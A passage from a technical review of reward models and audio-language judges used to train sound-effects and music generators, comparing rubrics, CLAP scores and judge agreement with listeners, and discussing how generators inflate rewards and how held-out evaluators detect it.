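Training only on the judge's preferred clips worked much worse than DPO. It reached 37.1% with three events, and FAD on AudioCaps rose from 3.4 to 32.4, meaning the audio was much less like real recordings. When the generator made new clips for each of five rounds of DPO, accuracy improved for three or four rounds and then leveled off. When later rounds reused the first round's pairs, joint accuracy fell after the second round and FAD rose sharply. Hung and colleagues saw a similar decline with fixed CLAP-ranked pairs, so the problem isn't specific to the judge's reward.

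### When the evaluator is related to the reward

Both groups used one model for training and another for evaluation, but the two models were related. Kuan, Kim and colleagues used two sizes of the same model, and Li and colleagues used two generations of models from the same developer. If the reward judge mislabels a rumble as a car, training will produce more rumbles, and a related evaluator may make the same error.

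The two generations of Qwen-Omni use separately trained audio encoders. Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder started from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, according to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). For Qwen3-Omni, the developer trained a new encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, about 90% of it for speech recognition, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). Both encoders therefore learned mainly from speech and might struggle with similar sound effects. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Omni probably have more in common than the two generations do.

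Evidence from text judges is mixed on how much model family matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, pairs of judges from the same family agreed about as often as other pairs. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with people (a kappa of 0.46 against 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

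A judge from another company may therefore be less of an independent check than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten text judges. If every pair has an error correlation of c, then n judges carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent ones. Ten judges count as 3.5, and two count as 1.65. The errors of the most accurate judges were even more strongly correlated, including those of judges from different providers. These figures come from text, and audio judges could be better or worse in this respect.

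For Resonate, shared errors could easily explain the judge reward's small lead over CLAP. They explain the other group's results less convincingly, because the listening test didn't involve a judge. On the evaluation judge's joint accuracy, CLAP-ranked training achieved 31% of the gain from judge-ranked training on AudioCaps and 41% on S3Bench. In listeners' relevance ratings, it achieved only 18%. If the evaluation judge had overrated the judge-trained model, listeners should have found a smaller difference between the two models than the judge did, but they found a larger one. With three raters, this is only a rough check, and it can't rule out inflated scores on particular kinds of sounds.

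The test prompts are also fairly close to the training prompts. The wording of the templates differs, but the training templates, the lists of two to four sounds and S3Bench all use sound labels from the same collection, ESC-50. The results show that the generator can handle new wordings and combinations of sounds, but they are weaker evidence of how it handles sounds outside ESC-50.

### Order scores and prompts with four events

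The order scores cover only clips that the judge marks as complete, which with four events were 24.0% of clips before training and 41.3% after. The clips that became complete probably come from harder prompts, which would make the improvement in order look smaller than it is. Another problem is that when the judge mistakenly answers "yes" for a missing sound, it then has to assign that sound a place in the sequence. Joint accuracy covers every clip, so it is fairer for comparing models.

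By that measure, four-event prompts remain difficult. The judge-trained model got everything right 18.4% of the time, up from a starting rate of 7.6%. Part of the reason is that even a small chance of missing each event makes it much less likely that all four appear. The model produced each individual event 81.4% of the time. If the events were independent, all four would appear in 44% of clips, close to the observed 41.3%. The order was right in fewer than half of the clips that contained all four events.

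The training method may also run short of examples on such prompts, because it needs at least one clip that passes every check. If the starting model succeeds 7.6% of the time and makes five clips per prompt, at most about a third of four-event prompts will yield a fully correct clip, and the rest will contribute no pair. One could relax the rule and prefer a clip with three of the four events to a clip with two, but this would sometimes teach the model to make incomplete clips. Generating new clips in each round should also help, since the success rate rises during training.

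### AnyAudio-Judge and rubric rewards

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyAudio-Judge*, extend the idea of separate questions to any detail in a prompt. A language model turns the prompt into a list of yes-or-no statements, called a rubric, with more statements for longer prompts. The judge gives a yes-probability $p_j$ for each one, and the score is the average:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j$$

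Averaging the probabilities penalizes a missing sound less than the pass-or-fail rule does. Suppose a clip has three of four sounds, and the judge assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. Its average is 0.74, higher than the 0.70 for a clip that has all four sounds but where the judge is only 70% sure of each. Multiplying the probabilities would reverse the ranking (0.09 against 0.24), so a product or a minimum may be a better reward when every event matters.

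They tested judges on matched and mismatched pairs of clips and captions. Some mismatched captions belonged to other clips, and others had a sound added, replaced or moved. Half the pairs matched, so guessing gives 50%. These are the accuracies with English captions for sound effects:

| Judge | Real clips, one question | Real clips, rubric | Generated clips, one question | Generated clips, rubric |
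|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.4% | 67.4% | 51.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 54.1% | 73.3% | 58.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| AnyAudio-Judge | – | 78.7% | – | 84.7% |

The rubric made a big difference for the Qwen models and a small one for Gemini. The one-question results are based only on each model's verdict of match or mismatch. As with the BATON labels, a model can score near 50% on these verdicts even if its yes-probability ranks the clips reasonably well, so the table probably exaggerates how much a rubric would improve a reward.

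AnyAudio-Judge is a version of Qwen3-Omni that Li, Tan and colleagues trained on 105,000 examples with rubrics, 30,000 of them sound effects. Averaged over speech, sound, music and mixed audio in English, the model's accuracy before fine-tuning was 64.2% with one question and 76.8% with a rubric. Fine-tuning raised it to 83.8%, and GRPO on the harder examples added less than a percentage point.

A weakness of this benchmark is that it used CLAP rather than human listeners to label which generated clips matched their captions. If a clip lacks a faint second sound but has a high CLAPScore, the benchmark counts it as a match and marks a judge wrong for rejecting it.

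PAM's human ratings are a better test. AnyAudio-Judge's LCC is 0.614, compared with 0.518 for the yes-probability from the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. But Kendall's tau, which depends only on the ranking, is nearly the same for both, at 0.435 and 0.429. On this dataset, a much larger model with special training and a rubric has almost no advantage in choosing the better of two clips. Its advantage could well be greater on long prompts, where one question has to cover many details.

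Li, Tan and colleagues used their judge as a GRPO reward to train a speech generator that follows instructions about how to speak, but they didn't train a sound-effects generator. The reward rose steadily, and both Gemini's scores and human preferences favored the trained model over the original. A smaller version of the judge, *AnyAudio-Judge-7B*, would take less compute to run during training. It is built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so a developer who already uses a Qwen judge as the reward would need something else, preferably listeners, to check the result.

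## Style, instruments and other musical attributes

A sound-effects prompt mostly names things that either happen in the clip or don't, while a music prompt can mix several kinds of request, as in "a tense piece in D minor at 90 beats per minute, with a distorted guitar over a clean piano". The tempo is a number, and the key is one of 24 combinations of a home note with major or minor, which a trained musician can usually name. Whether the piece is tense is a matter of judgment. The instruments are either there or not, although a good synthesizer can make this hard to tell. "Distorted" describes only the guitar and "clean" only the piano, so it isn't enough for there to be distortion somewhere in the mix.

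Even measurable attributes such as tempo and key can be ambiguous. People can tap along to the same piece at 60 or 120 beats per minute, and D minor shares its notes with F major.

Many requests also leave most of the music unspecified. *MIRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 requests based on ones from users of the music platform Mureka. One is for upbeat battle music for a video game set on a plain, with flutes, wind textures and African drums. A language model drafted a list of requirements for each request, and a music expert revised it. Six of the twelve requirements for the battle music come from the request. The other six, such as a bright major key and drums that gradually intensify, are what the expert thought the scene called for. A piece in a minor key might suit a battle just as well, so failing the major-key requirement doesn't show that the generator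 ignored the user.

### Which instrument has which property

In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch tested whether models can tell which property belongs to which instrument. An annotator labeled two instruments in each of 400 ten-second excerpts from real recordings, noting each instrument's timbre (140 excerpts), which one plays the melody (123) or which one enters first (137). Cheng and Lerch wrote two captions per excerpt in different styles, then made a false version of each by swapping the property between the instruments. For example, "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" became "a clean guitar and a distorted piano". A model is correct if it scores the true caption higher than the false one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

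The four contrastive models were a LAION-CLAP music checkpoint, Microsoft's 2023 CLAP, MuQ-MuLan and CLaMP 3. Their accuracy, averaged over the three properties, ranged from 43.1% to 51.9%. Only MuQ-MuLan (64.2%) and Microsoft CLAP (63.0%) scored clearly above chance on any property, and only on which instrument plays the melody. CLaMP 3 scored 33.7% on the same captions, and MuQ-MuLan scored 38.3% on which instrument enters first. Scores that far below chance probably reflect a preference for certain wordings.

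Much of this comes from the text encoders. Swapping the property moved the text vector by a median cosine distance of 0.007 to 0.030, depending on the model, while replacing words with synonyms, which keeps the meaning, moved it by 0.062 to 0.122. A clip will therefore score almost the same for "distorted guitar with clean piano" as for "clean guitar with distorted piano", so a generator trained on that score gets little extra reward for distorting the right instrument.

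The audio-language model, Qwen2-Audio, seemed to do better, with an average of 68.1%. But it reached 64.4% when it saw only the two captions and heard nothing, presumably because distorted guitars are more common than distorted pianos. The last two columns split the results with audio by whether that text-only choice was right:

| Property swapped | With audio | Captions only | Text-only choice right | Text-only choice wrong |
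|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 63.9% | 68.2% | 65% | 62% |
| Melody or accompaniment | 72.0% | 67.9% | 86% | 42% |
| First to enter | 69.0% | 57.3% | 92% | 38% |

For melody and order of entry, Qwen2-Audio mostly chose the same caption it would have chosen without the audio. For timbre, its accuracy hardly depended on its text-only choice, so the audio seems to have had some influence.

Like any constant bias, a preference for one caption cancels out when a developer compares clips for the same prompt. For that comparison, the score only needs to be higher for audio that fits the prompt better.

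Cheng and Lerch came closer to testing this with 300 pairs of mixes made from separately recorded instruments. The two mixes in a pair differ only in which instrument is silent for the first five seconds, and each of two captions is true of one mix. All five models scored between 49.7% and 53.8%, with Qwen2-Audio at 53.7%. But a model that scores one caption much higher than the other will choose it for both mixes and get 50%, even if the audio shifts its scores slightly in the right direction. Comparing both mixes with the same caption would be a better test of a reward. Qwen2-Audio dates from 2024, and newer judges such as Qwen2.5-Omni may do better on instruments, since they can often tell the order of everyday sounds.

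### Matching the prompt and sounding good

Most music prompts don't depend on such fine distinctions, so a score can fail these tests and still agree with listeners fairly often. Measuring this agreement requires separate ratings for how well a piece matches its prompt (alignment) and how good it is as music (musicality). *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines several collections of human judgments, including the music part of PAM and its own CMI-Pref. The music part of PAM has 500 clips rated on both alignment and musicality. For CMI-Pref, annotators heard two pieces for the same prompt and chose the better one on each measure.

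The table gives rank correlations (SRCC) for PAM and the share of correct choices for CMI-Pref. The alignment column for CMI-Pref covers only the test pairs whose prompts have no lyrics or reference audio, about 125 of 500. SongEval's predictor and CMI-RM are trained on human ratings or preferences.

| Score | Alignment, PAM | Alignment, CMI-Pref | Musicality, PAM | Musicality, CMI-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
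| CLAP, default checkpoint | 0.452 | 60.8% | – | – |
| CLAP, music checkpoint | 0.288 | 67.2% | – | – |
| MuQ-MuLan | 0.474 | 64.8% | – | – |
| CLaMP 3 | 0.301 | 63.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.591 | 67.2% | 0.411 | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.418 | 71.2% | 0.436 | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.537 | 67.2% | 0.597 | 65.8% |
| SongEval's predictor | – | – | 0.698 | 72.4% |
| CMI-RM | 0.524 | 64.8% | 0.699 | 77.8% |

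On PAM, Qwen3-Omni follows alignment ratings better than any embedding score. On CMI-Pref, which is closer to how a reward is used, the scores are hard to tell apart because each percentage is based on 125 pairs and has a standard error of about 4 points. Three annotators who repeated the whole test agreed with the original alignment choices only 75.0% of the time, so a score of 67% or 71% is not far below what another person would get.

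The default CLAP checkpoint does better than the music checkpoint on PAM, where the correlation pools clips from many prompts, but worse on CMI-Pref.

Judging musicality is a different skill from judging whether music matches its prompt. CMI-RM, a small network on top of MuQ-MuLan's encoders, outputs a separate score for each. It is among the best at judging musicality but does not stand out on alignment when the prompt is only text.

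*MusicEval* (2025) is a larger collection of 2,748 clips from 31 models. Five music experts rated each clip from 1 to 5 for overall impression and for alignment. According to *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025), the organizers also included human-made music and repeated clips to check that the experts were consistent. Ma and colleagues used only the overall impression ratings because they found mismatches among the audio files, file names and prompts. Other researchers use the alignment ratings, but their results will understate how well a score works if some clips have the wrong prompt.

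In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested five judges on the whole collection. Among clips from the same generator, the rank correlation between the judges' scores and alignment ratings ranged from 0.17 for Qwen2-Audio to 0.34 for Qwen3-Omni. These correlations are low, but a single expert's ratings also have a correlation of only 0.33 with the average of the other experts'.

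More worryingly, one can reach 0.28 without hearing the clip, by using the ratings of other generators' clips for the same prompt, and four of the five judges did worse than that. Knowing which prompts are hard does not make a judge useful as a reward, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced each clip with another generator's clip for the same prompt. All five judges' alignment scores followed the new clip, not the one it replaced. The effect was weakest for Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, which scored a clip 0.12 standard deviations higher when experts had rated it one standard deviation higher, compared with 0.31 for Qwen3-Omni.

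When a judge is asked to rate quality, its score may also reflect how well the clip matches the prompt. Qwen3-Omni's quality scores followed the experts' alignment ratings (a coefficient of 0.37) much more than their quality ratings (0.07). Pairing a clip with the wrong prompt lowered its quality score by 1.05 points on a five-point scale. The experts' quality and alignment ratings also had a correlation of 0.74 among clips from the same generator.

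Subtracting scores doesn't separate musicality from alignment either. The preference model in *TuneJury* can score a clip with or without its prompt, so subtracting the score without the prompt should leave alignment if that score measures musicality. The difference had a rank correlation of −0.30 with alignment ratings on PAM and 0.02 on MusicEval. The model learned from overall preferences, and nothing in its training made the prompt's contribution to the score represent alignment. A developer who wants an alignment reward therefore needs alignment labels, or a judge that answers specific questions about the prompt.

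### One question per attribute

Specific questions do help with music. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MQAScore*, asked Qwen3-Omni either whether a clip matches a full caption or whether it matches a single attribute, such as "calm". In both cases they replaced the attribute with a very different one and checked whether the true version scored higher. Asking about the attribute alone raised the AUC from 0.776 to 0.943 for mood, from 0.870 to 0.966 for vocals and from 0.718 to 0.842 for usage (what the music is for, such as dancing). When one word in a full caption is wrong, the rest of the caption still matches the clip, which makes the error harder to detect.

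Liu and colleagues compared four ways to score individual requirements. Three use Music Flamingo, an audio-language model specialized in music. It either gives a yes-probability for the requirement, rates it from 1 to 5, or writes a caption that a text model then compares with the requirement. The fourth is CLAPScore. Experts supplied 1,536 ratings of single requirements, covering 100 clips for 25 requests:

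| Procedure | SRCC, single requirements | SRCC, whole clips | Better of two clips for one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-probability | 0.690 | 0.823 | 79.6% |
| Direct rating | 0.552 | 0.743 | 72.8% |
| Caption, then compare | 0.436 | 0.608 | 57.8% |
| CLAPScore | 0.245 | 0.331 | 62.6% |

The yes-probability ranks first, as it did for sound effects. The caption method is worst at choosing between clips for one request, perhaps because one caption can't cover the 15 or so requirements in a typical list. The 147 comparisons reuse the same 100 clips, and each rating comes from one expert, so the smaller gaps in the last column are uncertain.

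The choice of model mattered about as much as the procedure. With yes-probabilities, Qwen3-Omni reached only 0.509 on single requirements. But in the tests by Lee and colleagues, it had a higher AUC than Music Flamingo on every attribute, while Music Flamingo agreed more often with musicians' labels for mood and instruments, so neither model is clearly the better music judge.

Liu and colleagues used the yes-probabilities to search for better prompts, without changing the generator. Their system makes a clip, checks it against a list of requirements, rewrites the prompt to fix the weakest ones and tries again. With nine clips per request, ACE-Step v1.5's average score on the experts' lists, which the system has no access to, rose from 67.6 to 76.3. Experts who didn't know which system had made each clip also rated the results higher on average for matching the request.

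Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Music Generation via Structured Captions and Interpretable Evaluation*, arrange the questions in a graph, which they call Music DSG. A language model turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions of eleven types. Eight types stand on their own:

- whether an instrument, voice or section is present
- genre
- mood
- energy
- tempo
- key
- time signature
- whether the music leaves out something the prompt excludes

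The other three cover an instrument's attributes, counts, and relations such as which instrument enters first. These usually depend on earlier questions. For example, "Does the piano come before the violin?" only makes sense if both instruments are present.

Dedicated detectors handle the questions about tempo, key and time signature. For the rest, the score is the probability that Qwen3-Omni assigns to "yes". If a question depends on others, the method multiplies its probability by the average probability of those questions. It then averages the results within each question type and takes a weighted average across types. The weights are 1.5 for presence, genre, mood, tempo and exclusion; 0.5 for key, time signature and relations; and 1 for the other types.

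Suppose the prompt asks for a calm piece in D minor in which a piano enters before a violin. The judge gives 0.9 for the piano, 0.5 for the violin, 0.8 for the mood and 0.8 for the order, and the detector gives 0 for the key. The order question becomes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the score is

$$\frac{1.5 \times 0.7 + 1.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.56}{1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 0.63$$

In the right key, the same piece would score 0.76. Because key has a low weight, a generator trained on this score would gain little by learning to match it. Averaging the earlier answers is also lenient. If the violin had only a 0.1 probability of being present, the order question would still keep half its value, although a missing violin can't enter second. Multiplying by the lower of the two probabilities instead of their average would fix that.

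Wu and colleagues compared the score with listeners' preferences on 600 clips from three generators, and with MusicEval's alignment ratings. These are rank correlations:

| Score | General listeners | Professional musicians | MusicEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music DSG | 0.421 | 0.414 | 0.248 |
| Music DSG, plain yes or no | 0.351 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| AnyAudio-Judge, 30B | 0.414 | 0.385 | 0.225 |
| CLAP | 0.165 | 0.211 | 0.235 |
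| MuQ-MuLan | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.197 |

Music DSG far outperforms the embedding scores on the first two sets, which are private. On MusicEval's 413 test clips, its lead over CLAP is only 0.013, which could easily be chance. AnyAudio-Judge, which uses a list of questions without a graph or detectors, does nearly as well on every set, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking separate questions. Wu and colleagues used Music DSG to evaluate generators, not to train them.

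### Training on a rubric

Wang, Yang and colleagues did train generators on an audio-language model's answers, using a rubric for music in general. The judge rates each clip from 0 to 10 on seven dimensions, and the reward is the weighted average:

| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0.25 |
| Style and instrumentation | 0.15 |
| Structure and ending | 0.15 |
| Production quality | 0.15 |
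| Melody | 0.10 |
| Rhythm | 0.10 |
| Overall musicality | 0.10 |

For each dimension, the instructions list what to listen for and describe what ratings of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 mean. At most 40% of the weight depends on the prompt, so the reward largely favors good music. Unlike the yes-probability methods, it relies on numbers the judge writes out.

The three judges, Music Flamingo, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, were used without further training. One training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which used six clips per prompt and paired each of the top two with each of the bottom two. With all three judges, DPO slightly raised the small generator MusicGen's CLAPScore, predicted musicians' ratings (SongEval) and predicted audio quality (Audiobox). Ranking clips by any one of those metrics instead had lowered at least one of the others.

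DPO hardly changed the larger generator, ACE-Step v1, so they also trained it with DiffusionNFT, which generates new clips for every update. The method subtracts the average reward for the prompt from each clip's reward and divides by the spread over the whole batch to get an advantage A. It limits A to between −5 and 5 and converts it to a weight

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A}{10}$$

Training then minimizes $\rho\,\ell^+ + (1-\rho)\,\ell^-$, where $\ell^+$ is the generator's error in reconstructing the clip from a noisy version. The term $\ell^-$ is the same error, computed after reflecting the generator's prediction around that of an older copy of the generator. An above-average reward puts ρ above one half, which moves the generator towards the clip, and a below-average reward moves it away. Because the spread is computed over the whole batch, a group of nearly identical rewards produces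 only small updates, whereas GRPO would magnify the differences between them.

The results depended heavily on the judge, and on whether it rated all seven dimensions in one answer or one at a time. These are the changes after 125 updates, from starting values of about 0.22, 1.96 and 6.32:

| Judge | Ratings | CLAPScore | SongEval | Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Flamingo | Together | −0.039 | −0.22 | −0.92 |
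| Music Flamingo | One at a time | +0.013 | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Together | −0.058 | +1.20 | +0.88 |
| Qwen2-Audio | One at a time | −0.075 | +0.61 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Together | +0.008 | +0.02 | +0.42 |
| Qwen3-Omni | One at a time | +0.018 | +0.11 | +0.34 |

When Music Flamingo rated all seven dimensions together, it gave them the same score on more than 98% of clips. Its ratings of the trained generator rose on every dimension, but all three outside metrics fell. Training with Qwen2-Audio as the judge made the music more polished but cut CLAPScore by a quarter to a third, which suggests that the generator followed the prompt less closely. Only Qwen3-Omni improved all three outside metrics with both ways of rating.

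Seven listeners compared the best version, trained with Qwen3-Omni's separate ratings, with the original ACE-Step on 40 prompts. They preferred the trained version in 36 of 52 judgments (69%). A sign test gives p = 0.008, but it treats the judgments as independent. The interval that accounts for repeated prompts and listeners runs from 48% to 89%, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Listeners gave only an overall preference, so the test can't show that the music matched its prompts better.

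### Tempo, key and instruments

Wang, Yang and colleagues also trained ACE-Step to follow a requested tempo, key or set of instruments. For each attribute, they trained one version using Qwen3-Omni's ratings on a rubric for that attribute, and another using an analyzer built to measure it. They evaluated both versions with that analyzer.

- **Tempo.** A beat tracker estimates the tempo. The score is 1 within 5 beats per minute of the request and falls off beyond that, to about 0.42 for an error of 20. If the tracker reports 60 for a piece that should be at 120, the score is only 0.04, even if a listener would accept it.
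- **Key.** A key detector has to report exactly the requested key. F major counts as wrong when the prompt asks for D minor.
- **Instruments.** A tagger compares the requested instruments with the strongest unrequested one out of guitar, piano, synthesizer, bass and drums. A score of 0.5 means they are equally prominent. Adding drums to a piece can therefore lower its score even if the prompt didn't rule drums out.

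The table shows the highest value each version reached during training:

| Attribute | Before training | Qwen3-Omni's ratings | Analyzer as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo score | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Correct key | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| Instrument score | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Training on Qwen3-Omni's ratings produced about a quarter of the analyzer's gain for tempo and a sixth for instruments. The instrument gain soon disappeared. The tempo score was still rising when training ended, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

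Accuracy on key stayed at chance, which is 4.2% for 24 keys. An earlier check on 150 clips had shown that Qwen3-Omni rated clips in the right key no higher than clips in the wrong key. Its ratings still rose during training, so the generator learned to get higher ratings without getting better at producing the right key.

The analyzers' advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because the generators they evaluated were trained on the analyzers' own output and no one checked these clips by listening to them. Still, the analyzers at least measure the intended attributes, whereas the judge's ratings for key did not measure key.

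### Which attributes a judge can check

Lee and colleagues leave key, chords and tempo out of MQAScore because audio-language models have trouble detecting them. For the attributes they kept, 11 people with musical training labeled pairs taken from real recordings. For genre and instruments, they heard two clips and chose the one with the named attribute. For mood, vocals and usage, they heard one clip and chose between two descriptions. The table shows how often each score agreed with those labels, and how often the annotators agreed with each other:

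| Attribute | People | Qwen3-Omni | CLAP | MuQ-MuLan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 92.5% | 85.0% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Instrument | 82.3% | 79.7% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| Mood or theme | 84.6% | 86.4% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Vocals | 95.2% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Usage | 82.5% | 85.4% | 63.4% | 61.0% |

Qwen3-Omni comes close to human agreement on all five attributes. Judging by the percentages, each attribute was tested on only about 40 to 60 pairs, so most of the differences between Qwen3-Omni and people could be chance. Its gap with the embedding scores on mood is too large to be chance. A developer can reasonably use CLAP to check for a genre or an instrument, but not for a mood.

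These figures are probably higher than a reward would achieve in training, because Lee and colleagues dropped pairs without a clear answer, and the wrong descriptions for mood, vocals and usage were as different as possible from the right ones. Telling "calm" from "aggressive" is much easier than deciding which of four fairly calm clips is the calmest. The tests for genre and instruments are closer to what a reward does, since they compare two clips for one request.

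Tempo and key need dedicated analyzers, at least with the judges tested so far. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone, Ripollés and Roman, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni identified chords and transposed melodies almost perfectly from written notes (MIDI files) but did worse from audio, so their errors evidently come from processing the sound rather than from a lack of music theory. In *The MUSE Benchmark* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2025), Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 performed at or near chance on basic music perception, while Gemini Pro did well. Newer or larger judges may therefore eventually be able to check key and tempo, and a developer can easily test one on clips whose key and tempo are known.

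The hardest requests to check are those that assign a property to one instrument, such as being distorted, playing the melody or entering first. Embedding scores fail at this, and the one judge tested on musical swaps was not much better. Separating the instruments and asking about each track might work, as it did to some extent for sound events, but instruments playing together in the same key are probably harder to separate than the sounds of a dog and a car.

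## Detecting and limiting score inflation during training

A reward can rise because the generator is improving or because it is exploiting the score's errors, so developers can look for inflation with evaluators not used in training. They can also try to limit it by adding other rewards or restricting how far the generator moves from its starting point.

### Evaluators kept out of training

Wu, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynth*, trained a model that writes notes and settings for a software synthesizer. Given a text description, an existing generator (Stable Audio 3) first makes a clip, and AutoSynth then imitates it with the synthesizer. The GRPO reward had eight terms, including distance in Microsoft's 2023 CLAP (one minus the cosine). Two measures stayed out of the reward: the same kind of distance in LanguageBind, another pair of text and audio encoders, and predicted production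 quality from Audiobox-Aesthetics. The table shows each measure before and after GRPO:

| Test descriptions | CLAP distance | LanguageBind distance | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound design | 0.601 to 0.550 | 0.671 to 0.638 | 7.28 to 7.43 |
| FSD50K (real recordings) | 0.768 to 0.771 | 0.776 to 0.793 | 6.97 to 7.07 |

On sound-design descriptions, LanguageBind scores confirm the improvement in CLAP scores. On FSD50K, which includes many everyday sounds that the synthesizer can't make, both distances worsened slightly while predicted quality rose. Production quality is also a weaker check than LanguageBind, because two of the eight rewards were other outputs of the same Audiobox model.

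The same paper shows how related evaluators can be fooled together. CTAG, an older system, searches for synthesizer settings that raise the LAION-CLAP score, trying 50 candidates in each of 300 rounds. These are the distances on the sound-design descriptions:

| System | Microsoft CLAP | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|
| CTAG | 0.519 | 0.645 |
| Stable Audio 3 | 0.546 | 0.614 |
| AutoSynth | 0.550 | 0.638 |

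CTAG, whose search used LAION's CLAP, ranks first when scored with Microsoft's CLAP but last when scored with LanguageBind. Ten sound professionals also rated AutoSynth's clips a better match to the descriptions than CTAG's. The two CLAP models come from different organizations, but they have the same type of audio encoder and the same training objective, so they probably overrate many of the same sounds.

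A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. In the earlier example of best-of-16 selection, better matching added 0.39 standard deviations to the score and error added 1.38. Now suppose a second evaluator is equally accurate, and its errors have correlation c with those of the first. Its score rises by

$$0.39 + 1.38\,c$$

When the errors are independent, the second evaluator's score rises by 0.39, all due to better matching. When c = 0.5, it rises by 1.08, and almost two thirds of that rise is inflation.

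LanguageBind isn't fully independent of CLAP either, since it also compares one vector for the text with one for the audio. If it is as insensitive to order as CLAP, it won't detect when a generator puts sounds in the wrong order. Its scores also differed from listeners' ratings on FSD50K, where it ranked CTAG ahead of AutoSynth (0.723 against 0.793) but the professionals rated the two equally on alignment. The professionals didn't hear the pre-GRPO version of AutoSynth, so no human ratings show what GRPO itself changed.

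A metric that shares an encoder with the reward can still catch some exploits. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* describes a generator trained on clips labeled with scores from a preference ranker, so that developers can later request high-scoring music. The ranker partly relies on LAION-CLAP features and tends to favor vocals, and the generator learned to add vocal-like sounds. FAD, computed with the same CLAP encoder, revealed this because the reference recordings were all instrumental. FAD was 0.515, compared with 0.337 when the ranker scored only the instrumental part of each training clip.

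CLAPScore is a poorer check on that system because CLAP similarity had half the weight in choosing clips for the second training stage.

### Combining rewards

Adding a second reward can make it harder to gain by exploiting the first, but only if both affect the total. In SCORE, Jung and colleagues combine CLAP with Audiobox's production quality (PQ). CLAP scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, while PQ runs from 0 to 10. They subtract each score's mean μ and divide by its standard deviation σ, both measured on the training data, then take a weighted average:

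$$z = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{reward} = \alpha\, z_{\text{CLAP}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{PQ}}$$

Here is an example with invented scores for the prompt "a dog barks, then a car starts". Suppose CLAP has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and PQ has a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Clip | CLAP | PQ | Raw sum | Standardized CLAP | Standardized PQ | Reward (α = 0.5) |
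|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and car, slight hiss | 0.72 | 5.8 | 6.52 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dog only, very clean | 0.50 | 6.5 | 7.00 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The raw sum is higher for the clip without the car, because a difference of one standard deviation in PQ counts five times as much as one in CLAP. The standardized reward is higher for the complete clip.

The weight α works as intended, at least when the reward is only used to select clips. Jung and colleagues used a search that scores unfinished clips and continues from the best ones. Raising α from 0.25 to 0.75 increased CLAPScore from 0.69 to 0.74 and a separate judge's score from 90.6% to 92.4%, but lowered PQ from 6.47 to 6.09. Combining ranks did slightly worse than standardization. They didn't compare standardization with a raw sum or train a generator on the combined reward.

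Standardizing rewards over a whole dataset doesn't guarantee that they are balanced within one prompt. If the clips for a prompt have standard deviations of 0.03 in CLAP and 0.4 in PQ, these become 0.3 and 0.8 after standardization, so PQ still has most of the influence. The balance can also shift during training as the clips become more alike. A developer should therefore measure the spread of each reward within prompts periodically during training.

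Published descriptions often leave the balance between reward terms unclear. Gu and colleagues call their combined reward weighted, but they write it as a plain sum of CLAP, KL and FAD terms and give no weights. In their tests, FAD is around 160 while CLAPScore is around 0.55.

A reward for sound quality penalizes hiss, distortion and noise that might otherwise earn a high CLAP score. It can't detect missing or reversed events, because the quality model doesn't take the prompt as input. A clean recording of a dog scores well even if the prompt also asked for a car. If CLAP can't detect reversed events either, no choice of α will fix the order. In AutoSynth's results on FSD50K, quality rose and adherence slipped, as one would expect.

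A stricter way to combine rewards is to make one a condition for the other. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) describes a speech reward that drops to zero when a transcript of the speech has too many wrong characters. This stops the generator from getting a high score for expressive gibberish. For sound effects, the reward could be zero whenever a judge reports a missing event. However, every clip may fail on hard prompts, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. Ziv and colleagues' rule that a preferred clip must win on every reward has a similar drawback, since it discards many pairs.

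### Limiting how far the generator moves

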